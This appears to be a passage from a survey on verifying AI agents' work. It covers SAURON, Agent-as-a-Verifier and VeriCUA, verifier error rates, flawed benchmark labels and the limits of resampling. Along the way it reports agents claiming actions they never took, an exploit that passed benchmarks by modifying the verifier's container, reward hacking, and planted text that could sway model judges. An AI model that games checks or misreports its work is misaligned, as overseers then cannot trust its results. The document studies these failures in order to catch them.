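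If the log and the state disagree about an outcome, the verifier should usually rely on the state. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes verifier programs with this rule. The paper's reason is that an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, and only the database shows whether the booking was cancelled. If none of the available evidence can show whether the agent met a requirement, the program has to mark that requirement as unchecked.

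The environment needs protection from the agent too. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three coding-agent benchmarks without solving any task. The official verifiers ran their tests in a container that the agent could modify, and accepted the output.

### SAURON: checking every claim at its source

SAURON, the system from Sanayei and colleagues, uses both the log and the final state. In the spending-report task, after a run with 51 recorded events, the agent replied only that it had updated the report. One of the 30 criteria required the saved Amazon total to match the account data the agent had retrieved.

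A model called the investigator looks for evidence through small queries, so it never has to load the whole log. It finds one Amazon total in the saved report and a larger one in the account data. It submits each finding as a claim, together with the exact location of its source. A separate evidence verifier then fetches the content from that location and tests the claim. The test depends on the kind of claim:

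| Claim | How SAURON tests it |
|---|---|
| The stored house-fund goal is $20,000 | A program compares the claim with the stored value |
| The report blames February's overspending on one-off Amazon purchases | A model that sees only the claim and the cited passage decides whether the passage supports it |
| The agent emailed the report | SAURON rejects the claim because it cannot retrieve the cited source |

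If a claim is rejected, the investigator receives the reason and can revise the claim. Once it has enough verified claims, it proposes a verdict, in this case that the agent did not meet the criterion. A finalizer accepts the verdict only if the verified claims support it. SAURON then issues a receipt that lists those claims and their sources, so a reader can look up both Amazon totals. If the investigator runs out of budget, the remaining criteria count as unmet and are marked as missing evidence.

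SAURON scored an F1 of 0.96 on the human-labelled criteria using GPT-5.6 Sol. Gandalf, the best rival, scored 0.92 with the same model. SAURON's lead was larger on criteria about the agent's actions (0.97 against 0.90), which makes sense because Gandalf did not have the log in this comparison.

The planted-fault test gives a better idea of what SAURON's method adds, because Sanayei and colleagues also gave two rivals the full log:

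| Verifier | Faults caught | False alarms on clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 97% | 2% |
| Text-only judge with the full log | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf with the full log | 74% | 7% |

In one group of faulty runs, a tool had reported a value that was missing from the final state. SAURON separated these runs perfectly from the clean ones. Both methods it was compared with flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, although the log they were given contained the evidence.

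The 97% may overstate SAURON's performance on real failures. The team planted the faults using 13 templates, and SAURON has built-in claim types for some of the same faults, including missing tool calls and conflicts between log and state. The test also didn't include agents that had learned to fool SAURON. On a separate benchmark of real agent errors, SAURON still beat both rivals, but its F1 for identifying the kinds of error in a run was only 0.53 on the larger of two sets.

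Most of SAURON's accuracy seems to come from access to the right sources. Without the log, F1 fell by 0.15, though the test set had extra cases that depend on it. Removing the tests of individual claims lowered F1 by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%.

SAURON's verdicts differed from the human annotators' on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. In 48 of these cases, SAURON applied the criterion more strictly. For example, one criterion required the next Amazon Prime billing date to appear as May 22, 2026. The report gave "May 22" without the year, which the annotators accepted but SAURON rejected. All but three of the disagreements were about what the criterion meant, so better evidence would not have settled them.

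### Agent-as-a-Verifier: claims and required checks

People wrote the criteria for SAURON, whereas Agent-as-a-Verifier, from Sun and colleagues, derives its own criteria for an acceptable result. It returns a certificate containing the candidate's claims, the checks they need, the evidence from those checks and a verdict. Language models fill six roles, such as proposing a check or running it. An ordinary program coordinates them and computes every verdict, so no model can award a pass directly.

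The first model turns the run into a graph of claims. Some claims correspond to recorded tool calls and carry a digital fingerprint of the call and its result. Others are assertions, such as "the cleaned file has no duplicate rows". The final claim is that the delivered result does what the task asked. An arrow from one claim to another means the second relies on the first. The model builds the graph before any checking begins, so the results of the checks can't influence which claims the system tests.

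A second model lists the checks each claim needs. It has access to the log and the delivered files when the claim is an assertion, but for the final claim it is given nothing that the candidate wrote or delivered.

A critic then looks for situations in which every check on the list would pass even though the claim is false, and for correct results that one of the checks would reject. The second model revises the list to address these objections. If any objection remains after the last round (the experiments allowed four), the claim stays unverified.

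Every check also specifies what kind of evidence can settle it. If the task is to fix a program, a log line showing that the agent ran the tests and they passed is evidence from the record. If the verifier runs the tests itself on the delivered program, the result is evidence from the delivered state. When a check requires evidence from the delivered state, evidence from the record can neither satisfy nor refute it.

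One model proposes a procedure for each check, another carries it out, and a third reviews whether the procedure was suitable and the evidence sufficient. The program then gives each claim a status of its own:

| Results of the claim's checks | Status |
|---|---|
| A mandatory check refutes the claim | Refuted |
| Every check holds | Verified |
| Some checks were impossible in the captured environment and all the others hold | Partial |
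| Anything else, such as a crash or timeout | Unverified |

The statuses have an order, from refuted (lowest) through unverified and partial to verified. A claim inherits the weakest status it depends on. If v₀(c) is the status that claim c earns from its own checks, its overall status is

v(c) = min( v₀(c), min v(c′) over all claims c′ that c relies on )

For example, suppose an agent claims that it removed all duplicate rows from a file and that the remaining sales add up to $1,204. The addition is right, so the second claim's own status is verified. If the verifier could only partly check the first claim, the second becomes partial. If the first claim is refuted, so is the second. "Refuted" here means the agent's argument for the total has failed, although the total might still be right by luck.

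The final claim is exempt because its checks come from the task and don't rely on the agent's argument. Without this exemption, one false sentence in the agent's explanation would cause a good result to be refuted.

Two rules apply only to the final claim. If all its checks hold but all the evidence comes from the record, the claim is marked "unverified". If some of the evidence is weaker than a decisive test, for instance because the verifier read the code carefully but could not run it, the claim is marked "supported", one level below "verified".

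According to Sun and colleagues, the design never counts uncertainty as a pass. A crashed check or an unreadable reply adds no support for the candidate. But this protects only against uncertainty that the system detects, and a model can carry out the wrong check with high confidence.

### How well the certificates select runs

Agent-as-a-Verifier got credit for 30 of the 36 command-line tasks that had both passing and failing runs, compared with 24 for the score-based method of Kwok and colleagues. Both used GPT-5.6 Luna.

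The comparison is less favourable than it looks because Kwok's method works best with the probabilities behind a printed score, which this model does not expose. Its developers had reported a result equivalent to about 28 of the 36 using those probabilities from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Ties also count in an unusual way, because a task earns credit whenever a passing run is among those tied for first place. If one passing and one failing run tie, the verifier gets full credit, although a random choice between them would be right only half the time. If all five runs tie, credit is automatic. A system that had to deliver a single run, choosing randomly within ties, would be expected to succeed on 26 tasks rather than 30 if 8 of the 30 successes were ties between one passing and one failing run. Score-based methods gain less from this rule because their scores are rarely exactly equal.

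The paper gives two different rules for breaking ties between candidates with the same verdict. In the main text, the candidate that violates fewer of the task's optional requirements wins, while in an appendix, the candidate with the larger share of the task's required checks verified wins. The first rule would probably leave many more ties, so the interpretation of the 30 depends on which rule was used.

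Even without the problem of ties, 36 tasks are too few to establish the size of the advantage. If the methods were equally good, a net gain of six tasks could still mean six wins and no losses, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time, or nine wins and three losses, which would happen about 15% of the time.

In two of the six misses, the verifier approved a failing run after comparing it with something the agent had produced. In two others, it rejected the only passing run because it read the task too literally. In the remaining two, it could not run the decisive checks. One task needed an image-segmentation model that the verifier's sandbox could not run. In that situation, the system has to rank the candidates without having verified any of them.

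In another case the benchmark was probably wrong. The task asked for a fast numerical routine whose results satisfy a stated equation. After testing 4,083 inputs, the verifier found a small matrix with entries of very different magnitudes for which the equation fails. The benchmark had tested correctness on only one random matrix of each size and given the run full marks. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. It could also be an ordinary bug that the agent neglected to fix, since the agent's own stress test had reported a similar failure. The selection experiment treats the benchmark's grades as correct, so the refutation could only lower the verifier's score there.

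### Three videos instead of one

Agents that operate phones and desktops through the screen are especially hard to judge by what the screen shows. In one Android task from *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. A model that judged the final screenshot accepted the run, as did a checking script that a model had written for the task. VeriCUA read the phone's media store, found the extra clips and rejected the run.

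VeriCUA labels evidence by its source. The agent's statements count as "asserted" evidence, which can suggest where to look but can't establish that a requirement is met. File reads and database queries count as "attested". VeriCUA also separates lasting state from temporary state, because a screen can show edited text that the agent never saved. On a live device, one attested reading of lasting state can confirm that a requirement is met, but VeriCUA needs two separate checks that agree to reject it. If the evidence isn't enough to confirm or reject the requirement, VeriCUA abstains.

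The table gives false-accept rates in three live environments, with abstentions counted as rejections. OSWorld consists of desktop tasks, and ScienceBoard uses scientific software.

| Environment | Screenshot judge | Generated script | VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

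Part of this improvement comes from abstaining. On ScienceBoard, VeriCUA accepted 60.0% of the correct runs, whereas the generated scripts accepted 72.5%. Some of the remaining false accepts may be labeling errors. Sun, Yu and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false accepts on OSWorld to the official evaluator, which had wrongly marked those runs as failures.

VeriCUA reached a decision on 45% of the AndroidWorld runs when it could inspect only the screen, and on 82% when it could also read files and databases, with no additional false accepts. Given only recordings, it was barely more accurate than a single call to the same model on a set of 1,019 runs (87.2% against 87.0%), but much more accurate on the 284 hardest (70.4% against 57.0%).

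Although the evidence in the video case came from the media store, the case is a weaker test of whether VeriCUA can interpret instructions. The developers' prompt for writing requirements already uses "take one video" as an example and defines it as exactly one new video.

### The cost of inspection

SAURON cost about $3 per run with GPT-5.6 Sol, for an average of 26 criteria. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it cost 8 cents, but F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.91. Inspection can cost less than reading everything. Dücker and colleagues stopped one test of a judge that was given the whole log again for every criterion, because a single banking task cost $189.

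On live Android devices, one pass of VeriCUA took 97 seconds and used about 39,000 tokens, compared with 60 seconds and 16,000 tokens for a generated script. On one set of recordings, VeriCUA used around ten times as many tokens as three simpler judges combined.

Agent-as-a-Verifier is the slowest of the three. Producing a candidate run took about three minutes and cost 2 cents, while certifying it took tens of minutes. Sun and colleagues also had the verifier check an agent's claims during the work, which raised the number of command-line tasks solved from 63 to 73 out of 87. Runs took about ten times as long across the experiment's benchmarks. That delay may be acceptable before a costly or irreversible action but would be hard to justify for every routine output.

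### What still depends on a model's judgement

All three systems restrict what a model can decide alone, but they do so at different points:

| Decision | SAURON | Agent-as-a-Verifier | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the task requires | People | Model | Model |
| Where to look | Model | Model | Model |
| What the evidence shows | Program for exact claims, model for the rest | Model reviews the result of each check | Program or model, depending on the check |
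| How findings become a verdict | Model proposes, and the finalizer requires verified claims | Program | Program |

When a fixed rule combines the findings, the same findings always produce the same verdict. The rule can't correct for a model that misunderstood a requirement or trusted a source it shouldn't have. Agents also write much of what these verifiers read, and Sanayei and colleagues warn that text planted in a file or log could sway the model-based checks.

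Sun and colleagues tested how much a better model would help by replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Terra on runs with known errors. One task asked for the fifth most similar document to a query. The agent had ranked the documents wrongly, and Luna wrongly accepted the answer after comparing it with the agent's own recorded ranking. Terra required only facts that it could observe, such as which document the agent had ranked fifth and what the delivered file contained. One of its checks was unavailable, so the status was partial and the wrong answer was no longer accepted.

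Both models still made other errors. In a database-recovery task, they checked the recovered contents against the database that the agent itself had repaired. This check used the delivered state, but it could not show that the repair was right, because the agent had produced both the contents and the database. Both models also rejected a correct video-processing program because it imported "sys", a standard Python module, and the task had named only three other libraries.

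## Measuring a verifier's errors

To test a verifier, a developer runs it on outputs whose correctness is already known and counts its mistakes. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor summary of the result. If 90% of a generator's outputs are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate but catches no errors. A verifier that accepts 88% of the correct outputs and 2% of the wrong ones catches nearly every error, yet its accuracy is only 89%.

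Anyone who acts on accepted outputs needs to know the false-accept rate. This rate describes a verifier's verdicts, while the Brier score and ECE describe its scores, so the rate changes whenever the developer moves the threshold. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that the PRM ReasonEval-7B recognised 95.5% of correct steps but only 21.2% of wrong ones, a false-accept rate of 79% for steps. Only about 16% of the steps in the test were wrong, so its overall accuracy was still roughly 84%, about the same as a model that approved every step.

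### Two benchmarks for wrong steps

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 solutions by 12 Qwen and Llama models to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level mathematical training looked for the first wrong step in each, using a reference solution. Three experts had to agree, and if the first three did not, up to two more joined. The team dropped the solutions that still had no agreement, about 30% of the total.

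A verifier's F1 score is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of faulty solutions in which it finds the first error and b is the share of correct solutions it accepts. The table gives some of the original results on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets. The first two models are PRMs, and the others are general models prompted to criticise each step.

| Verifier | First error found | Correct solutions accepted | F1 |
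|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM | 14.2% | 73.0% | 23.8 |
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K | 29.8% | 86.3% | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 19.0% | 96.3% | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o | 45.2% | 65.6% | 53.5 |
| o1-mini | 74.8% | 91.7% | 82.4 |

The middle column is the true-accept rate for whole solutions. The false-accept rate is harder to work out, because a verifier also fails if it rejects a bad solution but marks the wrong step as the first error. The PRM trained on PRM800K failed to locate the first error in 70.2% of the bad solutions, so its false-accept rate is at most 70.2%.

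These results are now mostly of historical interest. By 2026, the 4-billion-parameter TIPS verifier nearly matched o1-mini's average over all four problem sets.

An F1 score can also barely change while the rates of the two kinds of error change a lot. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes extra training meant to make a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM accept fewer errors. On the MATH problems, the share of first errors it found rose from 67.0% to 72.6%, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 91.1% to 82.0%, and F1 went from 77.2 to 77.0. Whether the new version is better depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a rejected correct solution.

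PRMBench tests whether a verifier can find every wrong step, including those after the first. Song and colleagues took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain a particular kind of fault, such as a contradiction, a missing condition or a circular argument. With some additional correct solutions, the benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. Its PRMScore is a weighted average of two ordinary F1 scores, one for recognising wrong steps and one for recognising right ones. ProcessBench also uses a measure called F1, but it is not the ordinary F1 score.

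In the first PRMBench results, people scored 83.8, the best models scored 68.8, and the *Math-Shepherd* PRM scored 47.0, while random guessing would score 50. PRMs did worst on redundant and circular steps, partly because the benchmark counts redundant steps as errors even when they are true. Training on validity labels doesn't teach a PRM to reject such steps. Pisano and Navigli exclude PRMs trained on PRM800K from their PRMBench comparison because the benchmark's solutions come from the same data.

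### Finding errors and picking answers

Song and colleagues had seven PRMs each choose among eight solutions per problem, a test called best-of-8. *Math-Shepherd* came last on PRMBench but second on best-of-8, with 74.3% accuracy. The rank correlation between the two tests was −0.05. However, all seven PRMs scored between 72.7% and 75.1% on best-of-8, so their order on that test may be mostly noise. It is safer to conclude that best-of-8 hardly distinguishes PRMs that differ widely at finding errors, as with the Qwen team's PRMs.

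One reason is that best-of-N needs only a ranking, whereas finding errors needs a threshold. For PRMs with numerical scores, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) sets the ProcessBench threshold that gives the highest F1 on the benchmark's MATH problems. For best-of-N, it uses only the product or minimum of the step scores. A developer who will use a verifier to accept or reject outputs should therefore test it at the threshold they plan to use, and choose that threshold on separate data.

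The two tests also use different standards for a good solution. Zheng and colleagues found an error in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that reached the right final answer, and in 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions that did. A perfect step checker would therefore reject more than half of the Omni-MATH solutions that best-of-N counts as successes.

### Where the wrong outputs come from

The most relevant errors for testing a verifier are the ones its generator makes. A developer runs the generator on typical tasks, has people label the outputs, and counts how many of the wrong ones the verifier accepts. This estimates the false-accept rate in use. The number of labels needed grows as the generator improves. If only 5% of outputs are wrong, collecting 100 wrong ones takes about 2,000 labels. Rare kinds of error will still be missing from the sample. The estimate may not hold if the tasks or the generator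 change, particularly if a new version of the generator is trained to satisfy this verifier.

Using mistakes by other models takes less labelling work because many developers can share one labelled set, such as ProcessBench. A shared set is useful for comparing verifiers, but the error rates measured on it may not carry over to a new generator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions from two models. The difference between its true-accept and false-accept rates was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. A judge that accepted answers at random would have a difference of 0, so Mistral Large was moderately informative about Qwen's answers but nearly useless for Gemma's.

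The third option is to plant faults in correct outputs, as Song and colleagues did in PRMBench and Sanayei and colleagues did to test SAURON. Experimenters know where each fault is and can make as many as they need, including dangerous kinds that rarely occur naturally. They can then measure a false-accept rate for each kind of fault, but not the overall rate in use, because they chose how common each kind would be. Suppose a verifier accepts 3% of arithmetic slips and 40% of misread requirements. On a test with nine arithmetic slips for every misread requirement, its false-accept rate is 6.7%. If the generator makes the two mistakes equally often, the rate in use is 21.5%.

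A planted fault may also turn out not to be a fault. Volunteers who checked a tenth of PRMBench judged just over 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable. Zhang, Bai and colleagues made 133 altered versions of reference solutions to Terminal-Bench tasks by cutting or corrupting them, and the benchmark's own tests accepted 44. The researchers examined those 44 by hand and found that 34 still met every requirement of the task. If all 89 rejected versions were wrong, the tests accepted 10 of 99 wrong outputs, a false-accept rate of 10%. Counting every altered version as wrong would have given 33%.

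### When the reference labels are wrong

Errors in the labels matter most when the verifier is good. Suppose people labelled 100 outputs as wrong, but 5 of them are right. A verifier that accepts every right output and 1% of wrong ones will appear to have a false-accept rate of about 6%. Labelling mistakes are more likely on hard problems. Among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in ProcessBench, the first three experts agreed on the location of the error only 47.8% of the time.

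Software benchmarks usually take their labels from tests, which can be unfair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, in which at least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails immediately.

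The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose to examine, which its o3 model had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts. Unfair tests should be more common among these tasks than in the rest of the benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

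OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others let incomplete fixes pass. If a strict test fails a correct program, a verifier that accepts the program is scored as making a false accept. If a lax test passes a broken program, a verifier that rejects it is scored as making a false rejection, and one that accepts it is scored as correct.

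### Scoring verifiers that agents write

Zhang, Bai and colleagues had to screen out bad labels to evaluate Veritas, their system in which a coding agent writes a verifier for each task. They first tested the official verifiers on outputs of known correctness, including a reference solution, an empty run and near-misses that skip a step or change one value. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the official verifier separated correct outputs from incorrect ones on 89 of the 146 tasks. On 33 others it accepted at least one near-miss, and on 23 it gave full marks to an agent that did nothing. The team used official verdicts as labels only on tasks that passed such checks.

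Some defects show up without labels. MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, uses a model as its judge. The judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when given identical input twice with random sampling turned off.

The agent in Veritas writes its verifier from the task and the starting environment, without seeing a reference solution or any of the outputs that the verifier will judge. On the coding and command-line benchmarks, a probe then runs the verifier on something known to be wrong, such as the task's untouched starting state. A verifier that accepts the starting state would pass an agent that did no work. If the verifier fails the probe, the agent gets one chance to write a new one, and if that fails too, the system delivers the original. Veritas's verifiers rejected a run with no work done on 97% of 33 Terminal-Bench tasks.

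The team's main measure is Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement with the labels for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a verifier and the labels both pass 80% of outputs, they would agree 68% of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a κ of 0.69. Veritas scored higher than seven ordinary coding agents running the same model on all four benchmarks where tests or other programs supply the labels. On τ²-bench it scored 0.787, and the next best agent, Claude Code, scored 0.726. Two runs of plain Claude Code on this benchmark differed by 0.083, so Veritas's lead of 0.061 could be due to chance.

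κ has the same weakness as accuracy, since it combines both kinds of error. Veritas's κ of 0.465 on Terminal-Bench looks mediocre. With missing verdicts counted as mistakes, its verifiers accepted just 45% of the reference solutions, but they rejected 89% of the altered solutions that the official tests reject. They are too strict, which wastes good work but lets relatively little bad work through. Most of the defects that the team confirmed in official verifiers made them too lenient. Most of the test outputs were also constructed, and real attempts by agents may be harder to judge.

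### How many wrong outputs a test needs

A verifier that makes no mistakes in a small test may still make many in use. If its true false-accept rate is p, and the wrong outputs are independent, it rejects all 100 of them with probability (1 − p)^100. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.030

A false-accept rate of 3% would therefore produce a perfect result about one time in twenty. At 95% confidence, the test rules out only rates above 3%. For zero false accepts among n wrong outputs, the limit is roughly 3/n. The same reasoning gives limits when there are some false accepts:

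| False accepts | Wrong outputs tested | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 26% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 100 | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| 0 | 299 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 2,995 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 19 | 637 | 3.0% | 4.3% |

The last row uses the counts from SAURON's test on planted faults.

Only wrong outputs tighten these limits, because a correct output cannot be falsely accepted. A test on 1,000 outputs, 95% of them correct, includes only 50 wrong ones. Repeated attempts at one task add less evidence than attempts at different tasks, because they often share a mistake. If 100 wrong outputs are ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and all ten attempts at a task contain the same misreading, the evidence is closer to the first row than to the second. The limits also apply only to wrong outputs like those tested, not to kinds of fault that the test left out.

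### Correcting a pass rate for the verifier's errors

Developers often use a verifier to estimate how good a generator is, and report the share of outputs that it accepts. This share is biased, but known error rates make it possible to correct the bias. Let θ be the true share of correct outputs, t the true-accept rate and f the false-accept rate. The verifier then accepts a share

a = θt + (1 − θ)f

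and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and comes from work on imperfect medical tests:

θ = (a − f) / (t − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges. Its running example is a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, which accepts 42% of outputs from a generator that is right 20% of the time and 87% from one that is right 95% of the time. Raw pass rates therefore make weak generators look better than they are and strong ones look worse, which shrinks the difference between them. With this judge, an observed pass rate of 60% corresponds to a true accuracy of 50%.

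The correction adds uncertainty because t and f are themselves estimates from labelled outputs. If the judge assesses n new outputs, and its error rates come from m₁ correct and m₀ wrong labelled ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is about

[ a(1 − a)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² t(1 − t)/m₁ ] / (t − f)²

With n = 1,000 and 100 labelled outputs of each kind, the raw pass rate of 60% has a 95% interval of about ±3 points, which excludes the true value of 50%. The corrected estimate is 50%, with an interval of about ±10 points. Running the judge on an unlimited number of new outputs would narrow this only to about ±9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

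Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate between 95% and 99% of the time for six models. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so for some models, an estimated win rate of 50% could mean a true rate anywhere from the high thirties to the low sixties.

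With intervals this wide, the judge may not be worth using, because the same human labels could estimate the generator's quality directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that for a judge equally good at recognising right and wrong outputs, the corrected estimate can be more precise than this direct estimate only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough to beat the direct estimate, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

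The formula allows the share of correct outputs to differ between the labelled set and the new outputs, but t and f must be the same in both. Fiedler's biology example shows what happens when they are not. Gemma was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of its lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
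| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer much worse, because the formula divides by t − f, which is small when the judge is poor, and this magnifies any mismatch. Separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++, a related method, starts from the human labels for each model and gives less weight to a worse judge. It got the direction right, but its interval still missed the true value. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report t − f for every model they compare, and make weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

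## How much a passed check shows

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. If a generator produces 1,000 answers and 600 are correct, the verifier accepts 540 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, so its precision is 540/620, or 87%. On harder tasks, where only 100 of the 1,000 answers are correct, a verifier with the same error rates accepts 90 correct answers and 180 wrong ones, so its precision is 33%.

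This is Bayes' rule. If b is the base rate, t the true-accept rate and f the false-accept rate, then

precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

A passed check multiplies the odds that an output is correct by t/f, which is 4.5 here. Odds of 3 to 2 (60%) become 27 to 4 (87%), and odds of 1 to 9 (10%) become 1 to 2 (33%).

Lowering the false-accept rate usually improves precision far more than raising the true-accept rate. The last column of this table uses the rates measured for SAURON on planted faults (98% and 3%):

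| Base rate | t = 0.9, f = 0.2 | t = 1, f = 0.2 | t = 0.9, f = 0.1 | SAURON's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 87% | 88% | 93% | 98% |
| 10% | 33% | 36% | 50% | 78% |
| 1% | 4% | 5% | 8% | 25% |

A claim such as "87% of accepted outputs are correct" therefore has to be measured again for harder tasks. Putting the new base rate into the formula gives only a rough estimate, because the verifier's error rates can change with difficulty too. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a language model checking software patches was more lenient on easy issues. Forecasts of the share of accepted patches that would be correct were off by 5.4 percentage points with the same error rates for every issue, and by 2.7 points with rates that varied.

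### Resampling until a check passes

If sampling takes little compute, a developer might keep drawing samples until the verifier accepts one. Stroebl and colleagues explain why this cannot raise accuracy above the verifier's precision. On a given task, every new sample has the same chance of being correct, however many the verifier has already rejected. The first accepted sample is therefore correct with a probability equal to the verifier's precision on that task. Further attempts only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something.

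Iyengar gives the exact formula for N attempts. Let p be the chance that one sample is correct, a = pt the chance that it is correct and accepted, and s = pt + (1 − p)f the chance that it is accepted at all. The chance of ending up with a correct output is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the precision, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample. With p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2:

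| Attempts allowed | At least one sample is correct | The system returns a correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 26% |
| 10 | 65% | 32% |
| 50 | 99% | 33% |

With 50 attempts, a correct answer is almost always among the samples, but the system returns a wrong one two-thirds of the time. False accepts limit the system's accuracy, while false rejections only use up attempts. A verifier with no false accepts, such as a sound proof checker, avoids this limit, but *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that most domains lack one.

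Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested the prediction on 144 pairs of generator and verifier models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. They predicted each pair's improvement as the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy. The predictions matched the actual improvements better with ten attempts than with three, as expected if accuracy approaches precision as the number of attempts grows.

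### Weak generators and strong ones

Stroebl and colleagues used hidden tests to show that programs that pass the ordinary tests are wrong more often when a weaker model wrote them. One of their two benchmarks was HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. Most models wrote 200 programs for each task, and HumanEval+ supplied the hidden tests. A typical wrong program that passed was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the ordinary tests used only whole numbers.

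For several of the weaker models, even unlimited resampling could not match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. These models are long out of date, but the argument applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong answers. Stroebl and colleagues found that the effect came largely from tasks with poor tests.

Iyengar reanalysed the same programs and found what appears to be the opposite. The share of wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this false-accept rate rose almost perfectly in step with ability. Iyengar calls this a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but they measured a different rate, the share of accepted programs that were wrong.

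Both findings can hold because the two models have different base rates of correct programs. Suppose the strong model is right 85% of the time, the weak one is right 10% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. The tests accept 850 correct programs and about 47 wrong ones out of 1,000 from the strong model, so 5% of the accepted programs are wrong. They accept 100 correct programs and about 14 wrong ones out of 1,000 from the weak model, so 12% are wrong. The tests miss a larger share of the strong model's wrong programs, probably because those programs are closer to being right, but the strong model writes far fewer of them.

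A developer who upgrades the generator should therefore expect the false-accept rate to change, perhaps for the worse. Adjusting the threshold can help if the verifier gives numerical scores, but pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of a large and a small Llama model under 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the large model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. After Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, the large model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would produce.

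### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

Resampling looks worse once wrong outputs are penalized. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, and counted giving up as 0. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in their main comparison, even though they treated computing as free. With low penalties, the best number was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama-3.1-70B, and they could not explain the difference.

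The number is low because easy tasks drop out early. A simplified model in the paper, with settings measured for Llama 3.1 8B, shows how this works. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. Almost all easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so later attempts are mostly at hard tasks. The formulas give:

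| Attempt on which the program passes | Chance that it is correct | Attempt is worthwhile if the penalty is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 84% | 5.1 |
| 2nd | 58% | 1.4 |
| 3rd | 42% | 0.72 |
| 4th | 38% | 0.62 |

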